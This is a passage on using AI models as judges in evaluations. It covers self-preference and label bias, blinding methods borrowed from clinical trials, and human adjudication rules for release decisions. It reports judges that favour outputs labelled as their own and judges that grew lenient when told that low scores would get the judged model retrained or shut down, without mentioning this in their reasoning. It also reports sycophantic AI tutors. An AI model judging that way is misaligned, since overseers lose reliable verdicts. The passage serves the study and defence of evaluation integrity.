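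When the judges saw no labels, their apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. The researchers also left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections and gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time on every quality they rated.

The researchers then paired selections by the judge with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The prompt labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and each label was false half the time. Across 4,800 runs, the "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the quality. Selections averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, and it made no measurable difference who had really made them.

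All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

The effect also appeared on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Few evaluators would tell a judge that it wrote an output, although this can happen when a model reviews and revises its own work. The study does not establish whether labels matter as much for answers that a judge can verify.

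Real model names can also sway judges through the models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write blog posts on ten titles and pick the best post for each. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels but only 11.3% with true ones.

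Labels changed ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness much less, by at most 12 points out of 100. With only ten titles and three judges, these results are weak evidence of how today's judges treat particular brands, but they show that a true label can distort a verdict as badly as a false one.

### Small averages can hide large effects

Even a filename can act as a label. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three recent models four texts he had written himself, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude" and "Document_from_Gemini". Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points a judge added when the filename contained the name of its own model family instead of a rival's.

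| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The averages hide how much filenames changed the scores of individual texts. Claude's average of −0.10 combines a bonus of 0.75 on one text with penalties of about half a point on two others. Across all the filenames, the largest difference on a single text was 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between the texts that Claude scored highest and lowest on average.

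Subtracting an average label effect would therefore make some scores worse. The effect can also depend on how the file reaches the judge. In a small extra test with the exam answer, adding Claude's name raised the score Sonnet gave by 0.69 points when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file in a different setup. Evaluators who want to know whether labels matter have to test the software they use.

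### What clinical trials show about unblinded assessors

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with human assessors. In a clinical trial, the person who decides whether a wound has healed or a patient has improved may know who received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients.

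An odds ratio divides the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it. Unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36% lower than blinded assessors' (95% interval 4% to 57%), which exaggerated the benefit. If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically report a cut of about 49%.

Few errors were needed to produce this bias, since changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed it. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer in the control group. Equal leniency in both groups would have biased the comparison much less.

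In other trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, the unblinded assessors also overstated the benefit. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations when they rated patients on a subjective scale, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not, and found no difference in estimated effects on average. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18). A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that unblinded trials look more favorable. A later comparison of reported harms in 858 trials, *Influence of lack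 of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, also found no difference, with a ratio of 1.00.

Both sets of results can be right, partly because trials differ in more than blinding. Suppose a treatment multiplies the odds of failure by 0.60 in tightly controlled trials with blinded assessors, and by 0.75 in trials in everyday practice with unblinded assessors. If the unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit enough to lower that figure by 20%, they report 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The two kinds of trial then give the same result, which hides the bias. Moustgaard and colleagues thought that other flaws in unblinded trials would more often exaggerate the apparent effect of missing blinding than hide it, but they couldn't rule out this kind of cancellation.

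The estimates are also imprecise. Any average exaggeration from 4% to 14% would fit both intervals. The trials with two sets of assessors are unusual because 15 of the 21 tested surgery or another procedure, and most had highly subjective outcomes. The bias may be large in such settings and small elsewhere.

Comparisons within a trial give better evidence of how knowing the treatment affects a verdict than comparisons between trials, because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, another review, therefore rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. Moustgaard's group still recommends blinding wherever feasible.

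Evaluators of AI can give one judge the same outputs with and without labels, which repeats the stronger design at little cost, so they don't have to rely on averages from medicine. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct the bias once it has entered a trial. Evaluators who have kept the outputs can have an AI judge score them again without labels, a remedy that doctors lack.

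### How to blind an AI judge

Blinding has to cover everything the judge receives, including the material that software adds automatically. The main steps are:

1. Before judging starts, put someone who doesn't judge in charge of the key, the list that links each output to its condition. A script can do this job, but a judge that can open files must not be able to reach the key.
2. Remove model names, file paths, dates, system prompts and log entries that reveal the condition. Search the outputs themselves too, because a model sometimes states its own name.
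3. Give each output a random code and mix the conditions in random order. Codes that run from 1 to 1,000 for the old version and from 1,001 to 2,000 for the new one would be labels in themselves. For paired comparisons, also show both orders, because of position bias.
4. Judge each output or pair in a new conversation, so that earlier ones can't reveal a pattern.
5. Tell the judge what to look for, but not what the evaluators expect to find or what depends on the result.
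6. Settle the scoring rules, exclusions and analysis before anyone opens the key.

Surgeons have let someone else hold the key to the group assignments even when they perform part of the treatment. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes a trial in which a surgeon inserted a catheter and a technician then delivered or withheld the radiofrequency energy according to the patient's group, so the surgeon didn't need to know the group. In AI evaluation, the engineer who generates the outputs can likewise pass them to a colleague, who replaces the system names with codes, and not handle the verdicts until the end.

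The fifth step matters even when the prompt doesn't identify a model. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about consequences to the instructions of three judges. Depending on the version, it said that low scores would lead to the judged model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges then assessed the same 1,520 responses, some safe and some harmful.

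The judges generally became more lenient. Adding the sentence about release lowered the share of subtly harmful responses that one DeepSeek-R1 model flagged as unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so reading that reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem.

If the judge sees the same sentence with both versions of a chatbot, some of the leniency cancels out. But the effect was largest on borderline responses, so it could still hide a difference between the versions if one produces more of them. Leaving the sentence out avoids the problem.

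Hróbjartsson's group took a similar precaution with human raters. The colleagues who rated the 21 trials for possible flaws received copies with every comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out, so they couldn't adjust their ratings to fit the results.

A report should describe these steps, since readers can't tell from the word "blinded" alone what the judge received. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, of which 18 relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they maintained it.

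### Testing whether the blinding worked

After the judge has given all its verdicts, evaluators can ask it in new conversations to guess which condition produced each output. With 100 outputs from each of two conditions, random guessing would be right about half the time, and accuracy above about 57% would be unlikely by chance.

A judge can guess the condition better than chance without a leaked label if the treatment worked. Suppose 30 of 100 replies were harmful before safety training and 10 of 100 afterwards. A judge that guesses "before" for every harmful reply and "after" for every harmless one gets 120 of the 200 right, or 60%, from harmfulness alone. If it gets 75% right, something else is revealing the condition. Evaluators can look for that clue by checking the guesses separately for harmful and harmless replies.

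The test also can't show whether a clue affected the verdicts. In the story experiment, a simple statistical classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models' selections were therefore recognizable in principle, but the judges that could discriminate between selections showed no average preference for their own. A judge that can't guess the source may still be biased. In the preference leakage experiments described earlier, judges favored models trained on their own answers without being able to identify them.

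A second test directly measures how labels affect verdicts. Evaluators have the judge score each output in a sample without a label, with the true label and with a false one. If the verdicts change with the label, even a partial failure of blinding could distort the result. If they hardly change, a leak is less worrying, though the sample has to be large enough to reveal effects that vary between outputs, as Popov's did.

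### When blinding fails

Even when names are removed, judges can sometimes recognize their own writing by its style, and a distinctive layout can identify other models. As Popov notes, EU law has since 2026 required AI models to add machine-readable marks to the text they generate, so a judge able to read these marks could identify the text's source.

Evaluators can have a model that is neither the judge nor one of the judged models rewrite all the outputs in one style, as in the test with research proposals. But rewriting can change what the judge should be scoring. It might turn a vague warning into a clear one or drop a dangerous detail, so people should compare a sample of the rewritten outputs with the originals. If evaluators also want to measure style, rewriting is unsuitable, and they can instead standardize only the layout and report that the judge may have recognized which model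 wrote an output.

Sometimes the treatment is visible in the material being scored. Hróbjartsson's group excluded trials in which X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment, because the assessors could not be blind. Safety training can be just as obvious if the new version of a model ends every reply with the same warning.

If the warning is irrelevant to the criterion, the key holder can delete it from the judge's copy or add it to a sample of the old version's replies. If adding it raises those replies' scores, the judge is responding to the warning, since the advice is just as dangerous as before. When the warning is relevant, narrower criteria help. Asking whether a reply gives the dose of a drug leaves less room for bias than asking whether it seems responsible.

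Human labels from both versions can show whether the judge makes different errors on each. The labelers need the same blinding as the judge. Otherwise, their labels may contain the same bias, and a correction based on them would preserve it. If a visible treatment makes blinding impossible, the evaluators should describe the comparison as unblinded and rely mainly on criteria that a program or a precise rule can settle.

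Blinding can also remove information the judge needs. If an agent deletes a folder, the judge can't tell from the folder's contents alone whether the agent was following instructions or exceeding its permissions. The key holder can restore the missing facts in neutral, uniform wording, such as "The agent could read files but had no permission to delete them." The judge doesn't need the full log, which might also contain the model's name and the experiment's title.

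Hiding the treatment from a judge doesn't work when the judge needs to see it to score the reply. If a new version of a chatbot differs only in a system prompt that forbids medical advice, a judge can't check whether the chatbot obeyed the prompt without seeing it, but can still assess whether the reply would harm a patient. Evaluators can ask one judge to score harm without the prompt and another to check compliance with it, then report each result separately. If a single verdict needs both, the judge can record a blind score first and revise it after seeing the prompt. Keeping both scores lets readers see how much of the apparent improvement came from the replies and how much appeared only after the judge knew about the treatment.

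## When a person must decide, and how adjudication works

Blinding and a well-chosen panel reduce AI judges' errors but don't eliminate them, so evaluators must still choose which verdicts a person should check. One possible rule requires at least two AI judges and a named adjudicator for every measurement-grade result and every high-materiality decision. An adjudicator is a qualified person who gives the final verdict on contested or sampled items and records the reasons. This rule is stricter than the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which calls for human validation on a representative sample but treats a second judge as optional.

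### Why two judges and a named person

With a single judge, a reader can't tell wrong verdicts from right ones. In an example from *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), a model was asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. It answered January 1, 2023, but the reference answer was November 24, 2024. An AI judge accepted the model's answer, explaining that the date matched the information provided. Nothing in the verdict or explanation would have alerted a reader, but a second judge that compared the dates correctly would have disagreed, marking the item for review.

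Disagreement between judges reveals only some of their errors, as the earlier example of two judges and 1,000 items showed. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Three people then labeled a sample of 1,000, and their majority agreed with GPT-5.5 on 90.8% and with Claude on 91.5%. Because the judges rarely disagreed, they must have shared most of their errors. If the sample is representative, both departed from the human majority on at least 7% of responses.

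The adjudicator is named so that others can question the verdict and hold that person responsible for it. A person can also correct the rubric, which extra votes from AI judges can't do. If a rubric for medical advice has no rule about missed doses, two judges can follow it and still accept a dangerous answer. The adjudicator can add the rule and have the judges score everything again.

### Where the arrangement comes from

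A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question. Cochrane, an international network that publishes such reviews in medicine, requires at least two people to decide independently which studies qualify. They must also agree in advance how to settle disagreements, often by asking a third person. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which pairs of reviewers missed about 3%. If their oversights had been unrelated, pairs would have missed 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), so the second reader was nearly as useful as an independent one, whereas AI judges share far more of their errors.

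On some exams, testing companies have one person and one program score each essay, and a second person scores it if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed conditions for using such a program. The weighted kappa and correlation between its scores and human scores should each be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the same measure between two human scorers. Its average score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, which excludes a program that agrees well with people but is consistently too generous.

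In clinical trials, a committee of experts often reviews events that local doctors report, such as strokes. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Two experts independently reviewed each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The committee discussed their disagreements, and its chair broke ties. Committees confirmed 62% to 88% of the hospitalizations that doctors had attributed to heart failure, depending on the trial.

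### Committees often barely change the result

Although these committees reject many events, they rarely change a trial's conclusion. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) cites a Cochrane review of 47 trials that compared the treatment effect based on the committee's verdicts with the effect based on the local doctors'. The average ratio between the two was 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04). In 14 stroke trials it was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). The committees cost about £2,300 per changed verdict, and more than £100,000 in total in two of nine trials.

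One reason is that errors affecting both groups of patients equally only shrink a real difference, just as an AI judge's errors shrink the gap between two models. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) gives an example in which doctors miss 5% of events and wrongly report 5% of non-events. A true difference of 20 points then appears as 18, so even a perfect committee could restore only 2 points.

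Unblinded doctors may make errors that favor one treatment, and such errors are more dangerous. In simulations based on five stroke trials, Godolphin's group found that misclassifying only about 2% to 6% of patients in this way could change the result. In cancer trials without blinding, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors and central reviewers differed slightly on tumor progression but not on whether tumors responded to treatment.

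Adjudication can also matter when a result is close. In PARAGON-HF, one of the seven heart failure trials, the result was borderline under the committee's verdicts but nominally positive under the doctors' reports. The committee wasn't necessarily right, since nearly 92% of the events it rejected lacked enough documentation to meet its criteria. Across the seven trials, patients whose events the committees rejected were generally about as likely to die later as those whose events they confirmed.

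For AI evaluation, this suggests that a person doesn't need to review every verdict when a blinded judge compares two versions of a model and one is clearly ahead. Review is more valuable when the comparison is close, the judge can identify the versions, or the criterion is subjective. It is also more valuable when evaluators want a rate, such as the share of dangerous replies, instead of a comparison, because a judge's leniency can't cancel out without a second group. The adjudicator also needs the full evidence, because an incomplete log may lead them to reject a real failure.

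### Letting another model break the tie

DAFE replaces the human adjudicator with a model. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each compare an answer with a human-written reference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo decides if they disagree. For yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, but the third model judges only the disputed items. This saves less work when the first two judges often disagree, as they did on up to 44.3% of answers about recent events.

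Badshah and Sajjad compared DAFE with five single judges on four sets of questions answered by four models. DAFE had the highest kappa with human labels in all 16 comparisons. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, for example, its kappa was 0.684, while the best single judge's was 0.547. But DAFE never checks the items on which the first two judges agree, and the third model can make the same mistakes as the first two.

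A model is also a doubtful choice for settling items on which people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, in a matched comparison, people did better than AI judges overall on all three of its benchmarks, which included summaries of computer code. It also found that the advantage AI judges appear to have on contested items in some studies can come from comparing them with people on unequal terms or from how researchers select the items.

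### A guarantee for the verdicts a judge keeps

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that lets an AI judge decide only when it is confident enough. A small model judges first and passes items it is unsure about to a stronger one. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and evaluators can send the item to a person. The method guarantees that the verdicts it gives will agree with people at a rate the evaluators choose.

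The researchers measure the judge's confidence by showing it a few comparisons labeled by one person and asking for its verdict on a new item. They repeat this with examples from up to five people and average the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. If the verdict changes depending on whose examples the judge was given, its confidence is low. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one dataset from 0.217 to 0.095.

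The evaluators then use a calibration set to find the lowest acceptable confidence threshold. Suppose they want at least 90% agreement and have 500 items with human labels. They start with a high threshold and lower it step by step.

| Minimum confidence | Items the judge decides | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8% |
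| 0.8 | 300 | 20 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 36 | 9% | 11% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance variation in the calibration set. If the true rate were above this limit, there would be less than a 10% chance of seeing so few disagreements. The evaluators stop at 0.8 because at 0.7 the true rate could plausibly exceed 10%, even though the observed rate is 9%. The judge then decides about 60% of new items.

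Jung's group tested the method 1,000 times on votes from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people. The method met the target in 91.0% of runs, close to the intended 90%, and gave a verdict on 63.2% of items. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement rate alone, GPT-4 met the target in only 54.4% of runs. It agreed with people on about 78% of items when it had to judge every item.

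The guarantee assumes that the calibration items come from the same population as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. A new subject or language could be a larger change than a new set of models.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the items the judge decides. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 87% of 950 ordinary replies but only 50% of 50 replies about suicide. Its overall agreement is 85%, which meets the target but hides its failure on the replies that matter most. Like the alternative annotator test, the guarantee doesn't rule out errors that all favor one system or repeat the human majority's mistakes.

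People also find the items without a verdict harder. On average, 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer on these items, compared with 90.2% on those the judge decided, so one person's opinion may not be enough to settle them.

### When to call in a person

Six triggers for human review cover different kinds of error:

- The judges disagree, so at least one of them is wrong or the rubric is unclear.
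- A judge's confidence is low. Evaluators should set the cutoff from human labels, since stated confidence can be far too high. When Choi and colleagues asked eight models to answer questions with images, all were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points.
- The result is close to the decision threshold. If the limit for release is 3% unsafe replies and the estimate is 2.8%, a few wrong verdicts could reverse the decision.
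- A mistake would have severe consequences, as with a reply that gives a child's drug dose. A person should check such a reply even if both judges accept it.
- The output is unlike those in the calibration set, for example because it is in another language or much longer. The judge's measured error rates may not apply.
- A random draw selects the item from those on which the judges agreed. This is the only trigger that can show how many errors the others miss.

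A person who reviews only the replies a judge flags as harmful saves time and can correct false alarms, but never sees the harmful replies the judge missed. Suppose the judge misses 15% of harmful replies and the person wrongly clears 5% of the harmful ones it flags. If their errors are unrelated, the two together miss about 19%, more than either would alone. Kahan and colleagues examined the same practice in clinical trials, where committees often see only the events that local doctors report. They advise sending experts everything except clear non-events, which works only if the first assessor can recognize those reliably.

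*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows that reviewing a random sample of cases on which AI judges agree can reveal errors that reviewing only their disagreements would miss. Two AI judges checked whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken beliefs. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520, so labeling every disagreement as sycophancy without review would have been right 98% of the time. They also reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed, less than a sixth of all the cases they reviewed, and found sycophancy in 10 that both judges had passed.

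### The adjudicator's work

An adjudicator must be able to recognize the errors they are checking for, so a pharmacist should judge drug doses and a programmer should judge code. Kahan and colleagues recommend training assessors on test cases before a trial and checking during the trial that they still agree. Evaluators of AI systems can do the same with adjudicators, using a few outputs for which several experts have already settled the correct verdict.

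The adjudicator should have no stake in the result and, where possible, should not know which system produced an output. In the study of AI tutors, the researchers settled the disputed cases themselves. Their verdicts may all be right, but readers would have more reason to trust verdicts from someone with no stake in finding sycophancy.

The adjudicator should also reach a first verdict before seeing the judges' votes, because people tend to defer to machines. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestions were right, but only about 20% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to below 50%.

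*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used the riskier order, showing its two adjudicators the original label and both AI judges' reasons before they decided whether a text contained invented information. If the adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was the majority of their two labels, the AI judges' two labels and the original. Only two labels were possible, so the adjudicators' opposing votes canceled out, and the AI judges decided the outcome whenever they agreed with each other.

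With the votes still hidden, the adjudicator can record a first verdict, then read the judges' reasons and revise it, as long as the record keeps both versions. A judge may have noticed something the adjudicator overlooked, as models did when they exposed errors in physicists' solutions. If nearly all the revisions move toward the judges, evaluators can test for deference by mixing in a few false AI verdicts.

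Written reasons let others challenge a verdict and see when the rubric is at fault. If the adjudicator changes the rubric, the judges should score every output again, including those from any earlier version of the system used for comparison.

A second person should independently label a sample of the adjudicator's items. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that work with people, has two reviewers label each sampled item separately and a third settle their disagreements. Separate verdicts matter because, as Kahan's group points out, when assessors discuss an item, one dominant person can effectively decide the verdict for everyone.

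Replacing the second person with a model weakens this check. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a judge that defers on uncertain cases, planned for two people to review 183 items. Claude Fable 5.1 did the second review instead, and a human adjudicator decided only the items on which the model and the first person disagreed. The study reports this change and notes that the model may share the judges' faults. If the first person and the model made the same mistake on an item, the adjudicator would not have seen it.

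### A release decision from first score to final record

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Before testing, it decides to release the chatbot only if the 95% interval for its rate of unsafe replies lies entirely below 3%. Two AI judges from model families unrelated to the chatbot's score 2,000 replies that aren't labeled by chatbot version. The adjudicator, Maria Lind, is a hospital pharmacist with no ties to the developer. She has time to review 400 replies, so she takes every reply that at least one judge marked unsafe and a random sample of the rest. She sees the two groups mixed together, without the judges' votes.

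| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Reviewed by Lind | Unsafe according to Lind | Estimated unsafe in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Split | 110 | 110 | 22 | 22 |
| Both safe | 1,860 | 260 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 51 | 63 |

Lind found 51 unsafe replies among the 400 she reviewed, but that 13% overstates the chatbot's rate because she deliberately included the most suspicious replies. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise cautions that its human review covered selected cases and so could not estimate a judge's overall error rate. An overall estimate has to weight each group by its size. Two unsafe replies in a sample of 260 suggest about 14 among all 1,860 in that group. Adding the 49 found outside the sample brings the total to about 63, or 3.2% of all replies.

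Without the random sample, the developer would have counted 49 unsafe replies, or 2.5%, and might have released the chatbot. The sample showed that the rate could be from about 2.6% to 5%, so the chatbot fails the test.

One of the two replies that both judges missed told a patient who had forgotten a blood thinner to take a double dose the next day. Lind labeled it "unsafe" because a double dose could cause bleeding. She kept that verdict after reading the judges' explanations and added a rule about missed doses to the rubric. A second pharmacist labeled 40 of the replies Lind had reviewed, without seeing her verdicts, and agreed with her on 39. A third pharmacist upheld Lind's verdict on the one in dispute.

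The developer's head of safety postpones the release, and their name also goes in the record. The judges score all 2,000 replies again with the new rubric to find similar mistakes. After fixing the chatbot, the developer tests it on new questions because it used the old ones to guide the repairs.

The final record supplements the calibration report described earlier with the limit, the date the developer set it, both versions of the rubric, both judges' votes on every reply, and Lind's first and final verdicts with her reasons. It also shows how she selected the replies, how the estimate follows from the table, and who made the decision. An outsider could use it to check the calculation or dispute a particular verdict.

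### One judge and a larger random sample

Another design uses one judge and has people review only a random sample, much as Kim proposes. To compare it with the two-judge rule, suppose one of the judges in the example worked alone. It flagged 70 replies, of which 39 were unsafe, and missed the other 24. The table compares four designs, each with 400 human verdicts, if the true number of unsafe replies is 63. The margins are approximate, and with so few failures the real intervals would be lopsided.

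| Design | 95% margin in points | Unsafe replies people would find |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, 400 random replies | ±1.5 | 13 |
| One judge, 400 random replies | ±1.3 | 13 |
| One judge, all 70 flagged replies and 330 random others | ±1.0 | 43 |
| Two judges, all 140 flagged or split replies and 260 random others | ±0.9 | 51 |

The two-judge rule does better than the alternative here, but most of its advantage comes from sending flagged replies to a person, which also works with one judge. The second judge narrows the margin only slightly and finds eight more unsafe replies. It is still worth using when each failure is serious, because it costs far less than a pharmacist.

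Reviewing two judges' disagreements loses its advantage when errors are common and evaluators only want an average. Suppose two judges each misjudge 10% of 2,000 benchmark answers, equally often in each direction, and their errors correlate at 0.4. They disagree on 216 answers. If humans can give 400 verdicts, reviewing every disagreement leaves 184 for answers on which the judges agree, and the margin of error is about 2.8 points. Correcting one judge with 400 random human labels gives the same margin and is simpler, so it is the better choice in this case.

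Concentrating human labels on doubtful items can make an average less precise. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. Taking the same number from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because many labels went to small groups. Sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the error to 2.5 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a simple random sample.

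The two-judge rule is therefore too strict for measurement-grade averages, which don't need a second judge if people label a large enough random sample. It is also too loose, because two judges and an adjudicator are not enough for any measurement-grade result or high-materiality decision if the adjudicator sees only disagreements. A better rule would always require people to review a random sample of undisputed verdicts, and would require a named adjudicator whenever a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A second judge would be optional, and most useful for finding rare failures.
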